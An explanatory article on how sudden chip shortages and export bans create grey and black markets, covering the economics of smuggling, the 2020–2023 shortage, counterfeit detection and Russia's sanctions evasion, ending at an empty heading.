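# Black markets in chips after sudden shortages, and how to counter them

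## How a chip shortage creates a black market

A black market in chips is trade in semiconductors that breaks the law of at least one country involved, for example through export without a required licence or the sale of counterfeits. A grey market is trade in genuine chips outside the maker's authorised sellers, and may be legal. Both tend to grow after a supply shock, meaning a sudden fall in the number of chips available to some group of buyers. Buyers turned away by authorised sellers look for other sources, and brokers, smugglers and counterfeiters seek them out.

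Chip shortages have created black markets several times since 2020. Carmakers and electronics firms ran short of chips during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022, Western governments cut off chip sales to Russia, and the United States began barring China from buying the most capable AI chips. Ordinary memory chips became scarce in 2025 and 2026. The causes and remedies differ, but much of the economics is the same.

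### Who makes and sells advanced chips

Few companies take an advanced chip from design to sale on their own. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators (chips for training or running AI models), designs its products but owns no chip factories. It relies heavily on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, warned that this reliance exposes Nvidia to any disruption in Taiwan. TSMC makes the processors on discs of silicon called wafers. Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor. HBM consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory of computers. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, and outside packaging firms such as Amkor and SPIL take some of the overflow.

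*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes how finished accelerators usually reach their users. Nvidia sells them to companies such as Supermicro, which build them into servers, typically eight to a machine. The servers then go to cloud companies and AI laboratories, sometimes through multiple layers of distributors and resellers. The buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate large orders together. Further down the chain, neither Nvidia nor the server maker can easily see who ends up with the chips.

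AI accelerators are a tiny share of the chips sold but a very large share of their value. According to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, the industry sold about 1.05 trillion chips in 2025 at an average of 74 cents each, and fewer than 20 million AI chips were likely to bring in about half of all chip revenue in 2026. Their high value makes AI chips attractive to smugglers. Chips are also portable and need little support after the sale, as The Republic of Agora (2024) points out, whereas the most advanced chipmaking machines travel in truck-sized containers.

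### Why output rises slowly

Even a factory with spare capacity needs months to deliver chips. Silicon Forward's *Beyond the Fab* cites figures from the Japanese chipmaker Renesas for December 2023 of 16 to 18 weeks to process a wafer, then 8 to 10 weeks for packaging and testing. An order placed on the day a shortage begins would therefore arrive about half a year later. Most advanced factories have no spare capacity, and new ones take years to build.

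Spending more on one stage of production may not raise output if another stage is short. In December 2026 EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips, lacked optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers and packaging. A missing circuit board can delay a product even when its silicon is ready. Reports differ somewhat on which stage is tightest. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* identifies the main constraint as TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, which many new AI chips require, while TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* describes packaging as significantly tighter than wafer production. Packaging capacity depends on specialised equipment, and buyers were waiting up to eight months for it in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS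 price increase*.

Output is growing, but demand has grown faster. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that TSMC expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, up from $46.7 billion a year earlier. Producers must commit to new capacity long before they know what demand will be. In June 2025, for example, the trade publication DIGITIMES judged a packaging shortage in 2026 relatively unlikely, partly because US export restrictions would reduce accelerator sales to China. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging was still short in September 2026, as were 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers.

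### Three kinds of supply shock

Chips can become scarce when an earthquake, a fire, a blockade or the loss of a single input stops factories from making them. The component distributor Rand Technology gives the example of helium, which is essential to chip production and comes from a small number of regions. Without enough of it, a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other firms) may have to stop work, or ration what it has and put its most valuable products first. Buyers everywhere then compete for fewer chips.

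Chips can also become scarce while every factory runs at full capacity, if producers switch to more profitable products. Memory makers were earning gross margins of 60–70% on HBM in 2026, much more than on standard DRAM, according to an opinion article in Manufacturing Dive. This gave them a strong reason to move production towards AI customers and away from makers of phones and personal computers. The same shift has affected older and simpler chips. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) described chip designers who had customer orders but no factory capacity to fill them. *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (Liu, 2026) found that the industry generally expected these constraints to last longer than the pandemic-era shortage.

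A government can create a shortage by forbidding sales to one group of buyers, even if production doesn't fall. The United States did this to China with its export controls on AI chips, which require a government licence for listed goods. It imposed the controls in October 2022, tightened them in October 2023, and in April 2025 extended the licence requirement to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The research group Epoch AI concludes that the 2023 and 2025 changes both increased the incentive to smuggle.

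When production is lost or capacity is shifted elsewhere, chip prices rise worldwide, and a desperate buyer can usually pay a broker without breaking any law. Much of the resulting trade is grey, with some theft and counterfeiting, and it eventually ends as output increases. A ban makes chips more expensive inside the targeted country than outside it, and only illegal shipments can exploit the difference. Additional output elsewhere does not remove that difference, and may even make it easier to obtain chips for diversion, which means delivery to a buyer or destination other than the one declared.

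The two situations can overlap. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, guessed that a general shortage of AI chips caused most of the smuggling at that time. China could still legally buy the A800 and H800, slightly weakened versions of Nvidia's best chips, and they thought there would be almost no smuggling of the originals if enough of these were available. The controls of October 2023 then banned sales of both chips to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) lists growing worldwide demand among the reasons the controls are hard to enforce.

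### How rationing opens a price gap

A maker with too few chips can raise its price until enough buyers drop out, or it can hold its list price and decide who gets the chips, which is called allocation. Chip companies do some of both. TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% increase in its packaging prices in late 2026, but its packaging capacity goes largely to customers who reserved it in advance. Nvidia alone had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity for 2026, more than half of TSMC's total, according to a DigiTimes report cited in Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. A supplier may limit price increases because it wants to keep long-standing customers after the shortage ends, or because it has signed contracts that fix the price.

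How far the list price then falls below what buyers would pay depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Buyers who cannot do without a chip have a low elasticity. Suppose that it is 0.5 at every price and that supply drops by 30%. The price must rise until buyers want only 70% of the original quantity:

(new price ÷ old price)^(−0.5) = 0.7

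new price ÷ old price = 1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2.04

The market-clearing price, at which the quantity demanded equals the quantity on sale, roughly doubles. If the maker keeps a chip's list price at $30,000, anyone with an allocation can buy it at that price when others will pay about $61,000.

The size of the price increase depends on the assumptions. With an elasticity of 1, the same loss of supply raises the price by only 43%, while an elasticity of 0.25 more than quadruples it. If demand follows a straight line instead of a curve of constant elasticity, the price in the original example rises by 60%. The price rises in every case, and a modest loss of supply can produce a large resale margin when buyers have no substitute.

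That margin encourages customers to order more chips than they need and sell the surplus. Firms with little use for the chips also try to qualify as customers. A sales contract that forbids resale will discourage some of them, but the unserved buyers will want chips as much as before, and the few that reach the open market may cost even more. A higher list price would shift some of the reseller's profit to the maker, but it would not help buyers who cannot afford the chip at either price.

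### The smuggler's calculation

In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker, 1992), the American economist Gary Becker described driving to a student's examination when he was late. He weighed the likelihood and size of a parking fine against the price of a car park, and parked illegally on the street. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) builds a general theory on this reasoning. It assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere.

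A simple version for chips needs five quantities:

- *L*, the legal price at which the smuggler buys a chip
- *B*, the price it fetches on the black market
- *c*, the cost of handling, including transport, false papers and shell companies
- *d*, the chance of interception
- *F*, the penalty if the authorities intercept the chip, which they also confiscate

A successful delivery earns *B* − *L* − *c*. An interception costs *L* + *c* + *F*, since the smuggler has already paid for the chip and loses it. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected profit of

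(1 − *d*)(*B* − *L* − *c*) − *d*(*L* + *c* + *F*) = *B* − *L* − *c* − *d*(*B* + *F*)

and smuggling therefore pays as long as

*d* < (*B* − *L* − *c*) ÷ (*B* + *F*)

As an illustration, if *L* = 30, *B* = 45, *c* = 3 and *F* = 50, all in thousands of dollars, the threshold is 12 ÷ 95, or about 13%. A smuggler who expects to lose fewer than about one chip in eight comes out ahead. If scarcity then pushes the black-market price *B* to 90 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 57 ÷ 140, or about 41%, so enforcement that was strong enough before the shock may now be far too weak. To bring the threshold back to its old level through penalties alone, the government would have to raise *F* more than sevenfold, from 50 to about 361.

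Much of the deterrence in this example comes from confiscation. Economic models of crime differ on whether a convicted offender keeps any of the gain, according to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw. If the smuggler could deliver the chip, keep the proceeds and pay the fine later, the threshold would be (*B* − *L* − *c*) ÷ *F*. At a black-market price of 45, that is 24%, almost twice the figure with confiscation. At a price of 90, the profit of 57 exceeds the fine of 50, so smuggling would be profitable even for someone certain to be caught.

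Measured values are scarce, but the available estimates suggest that *d* and *c* have been low. Grunewald and Aird assumed in 2023 that about 2% of smuggled chips would be lost in transit through inspection, damage or theft, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 12%. They roughly estimated, with very wide margins, that smuggling adds about 25% to the cost per chip for a network of shell companies that place small orders, and about 3% for a front company that runs a real cloud business and buys in bulk. Grunewald and Fist note that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose it. They also estimate that the profits from three reported smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded that year's $55 million enforcement budget at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

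The formula also says something about prices. If smuggling is profitable, more people will try it, and their deliveries push the black-market price down until the expected profit disappears, at

*B* = (*L* + *c* + *dF*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With the values above and a 5% chance of interception, this comes to about 37, roughly a quarter more than the legal price. A small premium on banned chips may therefore be a bad sign for the government that banned them, because it can mean that smuggling is cheap and safe. It can also mean that few people want the chips, so the government needs to consider the volume of trade as well as the premium.

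### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most obvious omission is prison. Becker measures the cost of a sentence in money, as the income the prisoner forgoes plus the value he or she places on lost freedom and consumption. People who could earn more outside lose more from the same sentence, so it should worry the director of a legitimate distributor more than a hired courier. The formula also ignores attitudes to risk, because it assumes that smugglers care only about average profit. In Becker's model, people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionally higher penalty, and the reverse is true of people who dislike risk.

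An established server maker caught by the authorities may lose its chip supply and years of future profit, which in effect makes *F* very large. A shell company has no future business to protect, and its owners can replace it within days. The formula treats the whole operation as one person, but the distributor, broker, freight company and final buyer each face different risks. For example, a distributor who asks no questions may earn a normal sales margin at little legal risk.

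State backing can upset this calculation. A government that wants the chips for military or strategic reasons may pay more than any commercial buyer, shield its smugglers from prosecution and accept losses that would ruin a private trader. It may also hold back to protect its relations with other countries. Grunewald and Aird were especially unsure about these political consequences and about decisions inside the Chinese party state.

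Finally, the formula treats the chance of interception and the cost of handling as given, but smugglers can lower both by trading legally. In *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia*, Pitt (1979) sought to explain why Indonesian firms kept exporting rubber legally when they seemed to lose money on it. From 1955 to 1964, the domestic price was almost 37% above what a legal export would earn. Pitt argued that legal exports helped hide illegal ones, because a firm that bought large amounts of rubber and declared hardly any for export would attract inspectors. The cloud company that Grunewald and Aird imagined uses legal trade in the same way. It sends about 80% of its accelerators to China and keeps the rest running for real customers in case somebody visits.

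### Hoarding, resale, smuggling, theft and counterfeiting

Activities outside the authorised channels during a shortage differ in their legality and in the harm they do, though people often call them all a "black market".

| Activity | What happens | Usual legal position | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | A buyer orders or holds more chips than it needs | Legal, unless emergency rules forbid it | Deepens the shortage and misleads makers about demand |
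| Grey-market resale | Genuine chips change hands outside authorised sellers | Often legal, though it may breach a contract | Higher prices, lost warranties, uncertain origin |
| Smuggling | Genuine chips go to a place or buyer that the law forbids | Illegal in at least one country | Defeats the export control and takes chips from lawful buyers |
| Theft | Someone steals chips from a factory, warehouse or lorry | Illegal | Direct loss to the owner, delays, higher insurance and security costs |
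| Counterfeiting | A seller passes off fake, used or relabelled chips as genuine | Illegal | Equipment failures, with no addition to the supply of sound chips |

Hoarding is hard to tell apart from prudence. Nvidia's inventories grew from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July, but a company whose sales have doubled in a year needs more stock. A buyer is hoarding if it holds more chips than it is likely to use itself, and outsiders can rarely see that. Grey-market resale has benefits as well as harms, because it lets a factory that would otherwise stand idle buy chips from a firm with a surplus. The higher price is partly payment for that service.

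The same chip can pass from the grey market to the black market. A trader in Singapore may lawfully resell a server to a Malaysian company, which is a grey-market sale. The trade moves into the black market if the company then ships the server to China without a licence. Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides the route into four stages (initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from the port and transshipment through other countries) and argues that the risk compounds when smugglers combine tactics from different stages. The initial purchase may look like any other order when seen alone.

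Counterfeiters benefit when buyers are cut off from authorised sellers. These buyers have lost the simplest guarantee that a chip is genuine, and those buying banned chips can hardly complain to the manufacturer or the police. Grunewald and Fist think at least some of the Chinese online listings for banned accelerators are probably fake or offer counterfeit goods, so they treat the listings as evidence that a smuggling trade exists but as a poor guide to its size.

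## The shortage of 2020–2023

During the shortage that began in 2020, suppliers turned away buyers in almost every country, most of whom wanted cheap chips with old designs. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), which summarises more than 150 replies from chip producers and users, reports the worst shortages in microcontrollers (small processors that control a single function, such as releasing an airbag), analogue chips for power and radio signals, and optical sensors. Factories make many of these on 40- to 250-nanometre production lines, many generations behind the 3-nanometre lines used for AI accelerators.

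Equipment for making older chips was already hard to get before 2020, and electric cars and 5G were raising demand. The pandemic then closed factories and increased sales of electronics. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when the pandemic hit, as Morningstar's *What to do When Chips are Down* recounts, but car sales recovered sooner than they had expected. The head of the Dutch chipmaker NXP said in December 2020 that many customers had ordered too late, according to CarSifu's *Global chip shortage threatens production of cars, laptops, smartphones and more*. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei had also been stockpiling chips before US restrictions took effect in September 2020.

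Fires and a winter storm made the shortage worse. A fire stopped a factory of the Japanese chipmaker AKM in October 2020, a storm in Texas shut down Samsung and NXP plants in February 2021, and another fire hit Renesas in Japan in March 2021. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues, 2023) puts the losses to the plants' owners at about $100 million for AKM, $286–357 million for Samsung, $100 million for NXP and $171 million for Renesas. Losses further down the supply chain were far larger. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, which by some analysts' estimates cost them more than $210 billion in revenue, according to remarks by the US Department of Commerce. Kanungo and colleagues point out that one chip can usually meet only one demand, so a surplus of one type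 doesn't relieve a shortage of another.

The average lead time, the wait between ordering a chip and receiving it, rose from 13.6 weeks in May 2020 to 27.1 weeks in May 2022, according to data from the financial firm Susquehanna reported by fDi Intelligence (2022). Lead times for car chips were longer. They averaged 52 weeks and ranged from 6 to 198 in a June 2022 Reuters survey of 100 car chips, published by BusinessLIVE (2022).

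Buyers used up their stocks while they waited. In the Commerce survey, the median inventory fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, although factories had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020. These figures cover only the chips that respondents found hardest to get, so they overstate the shortage of chips in general. When a buyer had less than five days' supply of a chip, a two-week closure at one plant in Asia could stop a production line in the United States.

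### Over-ordering and brokers

A buyer who expects to receive only part of an order has good reason to order more than it needs, or to place the same order with several distributors and cancel the extras later. Angelo Katsoras, an analyst at National Bank of Canada, told Morningstar that companies hoarded because they suspected others were doing the same. Susquehanna still saw over-ordering in late summer 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022).

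The largest buyers, such as GM, Ford and Nissan, negotiated directly with chipmakers, paid more per part and accepted more stock. Volkswagen began doing the same in October 2022 and had deals with ten manufacturers by August 2023, according to CarSifu's *VW strikes direct supply deals for chips to avoid global shortage* (2023). Small firms lacked this leverage and often had to use independent brokers, many of them in Shenzhen, China's main chip-trading city.

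Chinese investigators found that carmakers' authorised suppliers raised most prices by 10–15% in 2021 and a few by 50%, according to SMM's *The chip costs 10 yuan and sells for 400 yuan*. Brokers' prices rose much more. After the AKM fire, distributors bought the company's chips abroad, where prices had not yet risen, and resold them in China for 20 to 30 times as much, a source at a trading platform said in a report relayed by CnEVPost (2021). The most extreme documented price was for a chip used in Bosch's electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid. Its price rose more than 300-fold on the black market, according to figures a Chinese car executive gave to Tang (2021) for *Bosch ESP Chip Price Soars Over 300 Times on China Black Market*.

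| Chip | Usual price | Broker price | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch stability-control chip | 13 yuan | About 4,000 yuan, September 2021 | About 300 | Tang |
| Car chips sold by three fined distributors | Under 10 yuan | Over 400 yuan, 2021 | Over 40 | SMM |
| Car chips in general | A few tens of yuan | Nearly 1,000 yuan, August 2021 | Tens | CnEVPost |
| Microcontrollers bought in Germany | $23.80 | $375 asked, $100 offered, July 2022 | 16 asked, 4 offered | BusinessLIVE |

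Some of these are asking prices, which can be well above what anyone pays. The microcontrollers in the last row belonged to Kelvin Pang, a Singapore broker who had 62,000 of them in a Hong Kong warehouse and had turned down $6.2 million for the lot. Pang told Reuters that he could wait, whereas the carmakers "have to eat."

Masatsune Yamaji of the research firm Gartner put typical broker prices at 10 to 20 times the normal level, which implies that buyers were very insensitive to price. A TrendForce analyst estimated in July 2022 that car suppliers needing 100 power-management chips were getting about 80. If the chips that brokers sold at those prices were also 20% short, the elasticity of demand was only about 0.07 to 0.1. That is plausible for a part that costs a few dollars but whose absence holds up the sale of a whole car.

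Most of this trade was grey, and analysts thought that brokers held far too few chips to end the shortage.

### China's fines for price-gouging

On 10 September 2021, China's State Administration for Market Regulation fined three distributors a total of 2.5 million yuan (about $387,000). They had sold some chips at up to 40 times the purchase price, whereas traders normally add 7–10%, according to China Daily's *Chinese regulator fines auto-chip dealers for price gouging* (2021). Chinese law lets most sellers set their own prices but forbids them to drive prices up improperly. The regulator argued that the distributors' own costs had barely changed, and that parts makers had to accept the quotes or owe their customers compensation. It also said the markups had not increased supply and had frightened other firms into stockpiling.

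That argument is strong against a trader who buys up stock already in China and holds it, but weaker against one who finds surplus chips in Germany and ships them to Shenzhen, because this adds to the Chinese supply and the trader does it for the margin.

The fines were small next to the profits. A distributor who bought at 10 yuan and sold at 400 would cover the combined penalty with about 6,400 chips, roughly a tenth of the number in Pang's warehouse. The regulator opened its investigation in August 2021. The Bosch chip cost 1,500 yuan on the open market at the start of that month, 2,500 yuan by the middle of it and about 4,000 by 14 September, four days after the fines. These prices give no sign that the investigation frightened sellers, though they are weak evidence because a COVID-19 outbreak had closed part of an STMicroelectronics plant in Malaysia that tests and packages the chips.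 The fines also did not determine who should get the chips, as an emergency allocation law would.

### Processors under clothing and in spare tyres

Smugglers also carried chips from Hong Kong into mainland China. On 16 June 2021 mainland customs officers stopped a nervous driver at the Hong Kong–Zhuhai–Macau Bridge and found 256 Intel processors taped to his chest and calves. Ten days later they found 52 more between the front seats of another vehicle, according to the South China Morning Post's *China busts chip smuggling operation from Hong Kong amid semiconductor supply crunch*. In July Hong Kong Customs (2021) intercepted a lorry carrying over 2,200 processors and 1,000 memory units among declared electronic parts. The haul, which also included phones and cosmetics, was worth about HK$4 million.

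The link that press reports drew between the June cases and the shortage is doubtful, because similar smuggling went on before and after the shortage. In May 2019 Hong Kong Customs (2019) found 1,824 processors inside a car's spare tyre. The city's largest seizure up to that time came in June 2023, when the shortage had eased. It involved over a billion new chips, worth about HK$1.20 each, on their way to the mainland through Singapore. Lo reported in *Hong Kong customs makes record HK$1.5 billion seizure of smuggled goods* that the smugglers stood to avoid more than HK$600 million in tariffs on the full shipment. In a smaller case in January 2025, reported by China Daily, the unpaid tax would have come to about 11% of the goods' value. Tax evasion explains this trade at least as well as scarcity does, and computer processors were not among the chips carmakers lacked.

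### How counterfeiters make chips and how buyers catch them

Most counterfeit chips contain real silicon. Recyclers heat discarded circuit boards until the solder melts, pull off the chips, clean them and straighten their legs. A counterfeiter then sands or coats the top of each chip and prints a new label, perhaps with a recent date or a higher speed grade. Other counterfeits are chips that failed the maker's tests and should have been scrapped, or cheap chips relabelled as expensive ones. A few packages contain no working circuit. In the Chinese car-chip trade of 2021, distributors stocked refurbished and counterfeit parts alongside genuine surplus, according to CnEVPost's source.

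A buyer first asks for documents that trace the chips through each owner back to the manufacturer, although a counterfeiter can forge these too. Sellers can also expose themselves by offering implausible quantities. The connector maker Omnetics learned that Chinese distributors were offering more of its product than it had ever made.

Physical inspection starts with a microscope, which can reveal sanding marks, uneven lettering or traces of old solder. Solvents may dissolve a false coating. X-rays show whether the silicon and its fine wires have the right size and layout, and batches that look identical from outside sometimes differ inside. Decapsulation removes the package, usually with acid, so that an inspector can read the maker's marks on the silicon. This destroys the chip, so buyers test only samples and can miss a few fakes mixed into a genuine batch.

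Electrical testing can miss a relabelled or recycled chip, because the chip may work perfectly well on the day of the test. It may then fail early, or fail in the heat and vibration of an engine bay. The US company ERAI collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics industry. According to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*, 24% of the suspected counterfeits in ERAI's 2025 data had passed an electrical test, 12% had failed one, and the rest had no electrical result reported. Suspect parts had therefore passed in two-thirds of the reports that gave a result.

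### The US defence rules

American defence contractors have less freedom to take that risk. A clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules, sets the order in which they must look for electronic parts, which the National Law Review describes as three tiers. If a part is in production or in authorised stock, the contractor must buy it from the original manufacturer, an authorised supplier, or a dealer that obtains its parts only from them. If the part is out of production and out of stock, the contractor may use a supplier it has vetted itself, but it is then responsible for the part's authenticity, and the government may review its choice. According to Virginia Tech's purchasing guidance, a contractor that buys a part anywhere else must promptly notify the government's contracting officer in writing, inspect, test and authenticate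 the part, and keep records.

The rules work better for obsolete parts than for parts in a shortage. A 2018 rule published on GovInfo limits the second tier to parts that are neither in production nor in stock. In 2021 many of the missing chips were still in production but took a year to arrive. A contractor who needed one could wait or buy from a broker under the third tier, paying a scarcity price as well as the cost of testing. Testing a small order does not cost much less than testing a large one, so the cost per chip is highest for someone who needs only a few, such as 50 for a radar. The contractor also carries the legal risk. The National Law Review calls the standard close to strict liability, under which a company is responsible for a counterfeit even if it took reasonable care.

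The Pentagon is now revising these regulations. *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* (2026) reports that interim changes took effect on 1 February 2026 and that formal rulemaking will follow. The changes include the part on quality assurance, which contains the counterfeit rules.

### Whether counterfeiting rose

ERAI's figures do not show counterfeits multiplying in the first two years of the shortage, although one would expect this when desperate buyers turn to unfamiliar sellers.

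| Year | Suspect parts reported to ERAI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 963 |
| 2020 | 463 |
| 2021 | 504 |
| 2022 | 768 |
| 2023 | 786 |
| 2024 | 1,055, including one batch of 248 fans |
| 2025 | 748 |

The figures for 2019 to 2021 come from Lee (2022). ERAI seems to have revised the 2021 figure, because Akhoundov's *2022 Annual Report* gives a 35% rise from 2021 to 2022, which implies about 570 parts in 2021. With either figure, reports fell by about half as the shortage began and were still below their 2019 level in 2023, when it was ending.

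Several things could hide a real increase. ERAI's president suggested that lockdowns in China had hampered counterfeiters, and that better fakes were escaping detection. Companies also avoid reporting counterfeits to protect their brands. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied 94% of the reports in 2022, so the data would not include counterfeits that a factory bought from a broker and fitted without testing. The starting year, 2019, is also a poor baseline because it had a shortage of capacitors, the small components that store charge. ERAI received 165 reports of suspect capacitors that year and only six in 2024, according to Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI’s Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* (2025). This drop is better evidence that counterfeiters follow shortages than the totals for 2020 and 2021.

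Availability is an uncertain guide to risk. Akhoundov's *2023 Annual Report* found that 33% of the parts reported in 2023 were still in production but had long lead times, and another 13% were readily available from authorised sellers. A year later, reported parts that were readily available outnumbered those with long lead times by more than two to one, though this may only mean that fewer chips had long lead times by then.

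Simple fraud did increase. In 2021, companies reported 101 cases to ERAI of wiring money for chips that never arrived, up from 70 in 2020 and 17 five years earlier. The pandemic may have made fake chips harder to manufacture, but sellers who ship nothing need only a website and a bank account.

### How the shortage ended

Chip prices collapsed in 2022. An STMicroelectronics car chip that sold for about 3,500 yuan in China in 2021 sold for about 600 by August 2022, and another chip fell from 200 yuan to 20, according to CGTN's *Smart chip prices collapse amid low market demands and high inventory* (2022). Worldwide shipments of personal computers in the second quarter were 12.6% lower than a year earlier, and smartphone shipments were 9% lower. Chip buyers cancelled orders and began using up their stockpiles.

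The Chinese fines probably contributed little to the improvement. Average lead times kept rising for eight months after the fines, and ten months after them Gartner estimated that broker prices were 10 to 20 times the normal level. New factories seem to have contributed only slightly more. Christopher Rolland, the Susquehanna analyst who tracked lead times, attributed the improvement mainly to weaker demand and less to increased supply, because much of the capacity that chipmakers had announced would not open until 2023 or later.

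Existing factories helped by changing what they made. United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese foundry, moved some capacity to car chips as its other customers cut back. Even so, supply of the chips that carmakers needed most recovered slowly. Bain's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner*, which used different data from Susquehanna's, reported that average lead times in January 2023 were still nearly three times their pre-pandemic level, with microcontrollers among the slowest to arrive.

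## Russia's chip supply after the sanctions of 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and other allies banned exports to Russia of chips and many other goods with military uses. South Korea and Taiwan, two of the largest chip producers, joined them. The bans caused a supply shock in Russia alone. US rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, such as an American company's chips from a Malaysian factory.

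The allies drew up a common high-priority list of the goods that Russia's weapons makers most needed, so that customs officers, companies and banks would know what to check first. The list now has 50 customs categories in six tiers. Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits, including processors, memory and amplifiers. The lower tiers range from radio and navigation equipment to bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. The categories are broad, so the import figures include a good deal of civilian equipment. The largest sellers of listed goods to Russia in 2023 included Hikvision and TP-Link, Chinese makers of security cameras and internet routers.

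### Collapse and recovery

In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) traced the trade through records of individual shipments into Russia. Their team at the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute followed both the listed goods and a wider set of 485 product codes, which adds items such as car parts but leaves out some mostly civilian goods, such as smartphones.

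| Period | Listed goods, monthly average | Wider set, monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021–February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March–July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August–December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January–October 2023 | $0.93 billion | $2.29 billion |

Russia had stocked up before the war. Its imports of listed goods averaged $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021, which implies about $0.89 billion a month in the other eleven months of the first period. Compared with that lower rate, Russia bought about $2.1 billion more in that quarter and about $1.6 billion less from March to July 2022. The extra purchases were worth more than the initial shortfall, though they probably did not consist of exactly the parts that were missing, and the war had raised demand. Even so, they gave Russian buyers time to find new suppliers.

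Most of the new suppliers were middlemen. In the first ten months of 2023, companies in mainland China made 38% of the sales of listed goods to Russia and companies in Hong Kong 31%, followed by Turkey with 7% and the United Arab Emirates with 3%. Firms based in the sanctioning countries still produced at least 44% of the goods, but less than 5% went to Russia directly from those countries. Hong Kong mattered most for chips. Its chip exports to Russia doubled to about $400 million after the invasion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). The research group C4ADS counted about $528 million of microelectronics going through the city to Russian companies in the first half of 2023, most of it from major American and European brands.

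Routes through the Caucasus and Central Asia attracted attention because they grew quickly from almost nothing, but they carried small volumes. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that the additional European exports of sanctioned goods to the region were a small fraction of the fall in direct exports to Russia, though the fraction was large for a few products.

### Why the import figures disagree

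*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) compares two sets of records on Russia's imports of Tier 1 chips. Exporting countries' reports to the United Nations show that imports fell to between a third and a half of their earlier level in 2022 and 2023. Russian customs data instead show that imports rose from $50–150 million a month in 2020 and early 2021 to about $200 million a month in early to mid-2023, with peaks of almost $300 million in December 2022 and December 2023.

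Exporters have a reason to hide these sales because the United States may punish them, so the Russian records are probably more accurate for those two years. After 2023 the Russian records became too incomplete to use, and the KSE Institute's later work relies on exporters' reports. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) accept that these reports undercount evasion and that China and Hong Kong are two important sources of the gap. They conclude that Russia's imports of listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period, but this figure probably overstates the fall.

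The Russian records, by contrast, may overstate how many chips Russia imported, because they measure money and prices had risen. Kossek and Stewart found that the weight of the imported chips fell slightly while their value rose. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) put Russia's supply of high-priority goods in 2023 at between 60% and 170% of the 2021 level.

### Western chips in Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators take apart the missiles and drones that land in their country and record the parts. By January 2024, the National Agency on Corruption Prevention had documented 2,797 foreign components. US companies had made 72% of them, and companies from all the sanctioning countries, including the US, had made 95%. Chinese companies had made 4%. Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, two American makers of analogue and other general-purpose chips, accounted for 14% and 13% of the components.

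The chips found in Russian missiles became stronger evidence of sanctions-breaking as the war went on, although Russia may have bought some of them before the ban. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) cites testimony from Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, that a growing share of the American chips in downed weapons dated from after the invasion. The Ukrainian government estimates that Russia's missile output rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month at the end of 2023.

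Little seems to have changed since. Ukrainian investigations described in *US chips outnumber China's in Russian missiles, Ukraine says* (Doluda, 2026) found that American chips still outnumbered Chinese ones in Russian missiles in August 2026. A week later, *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Russia was still using dozens of American and European components in its ballistic missiles.

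### Why cheap chips are hard to control

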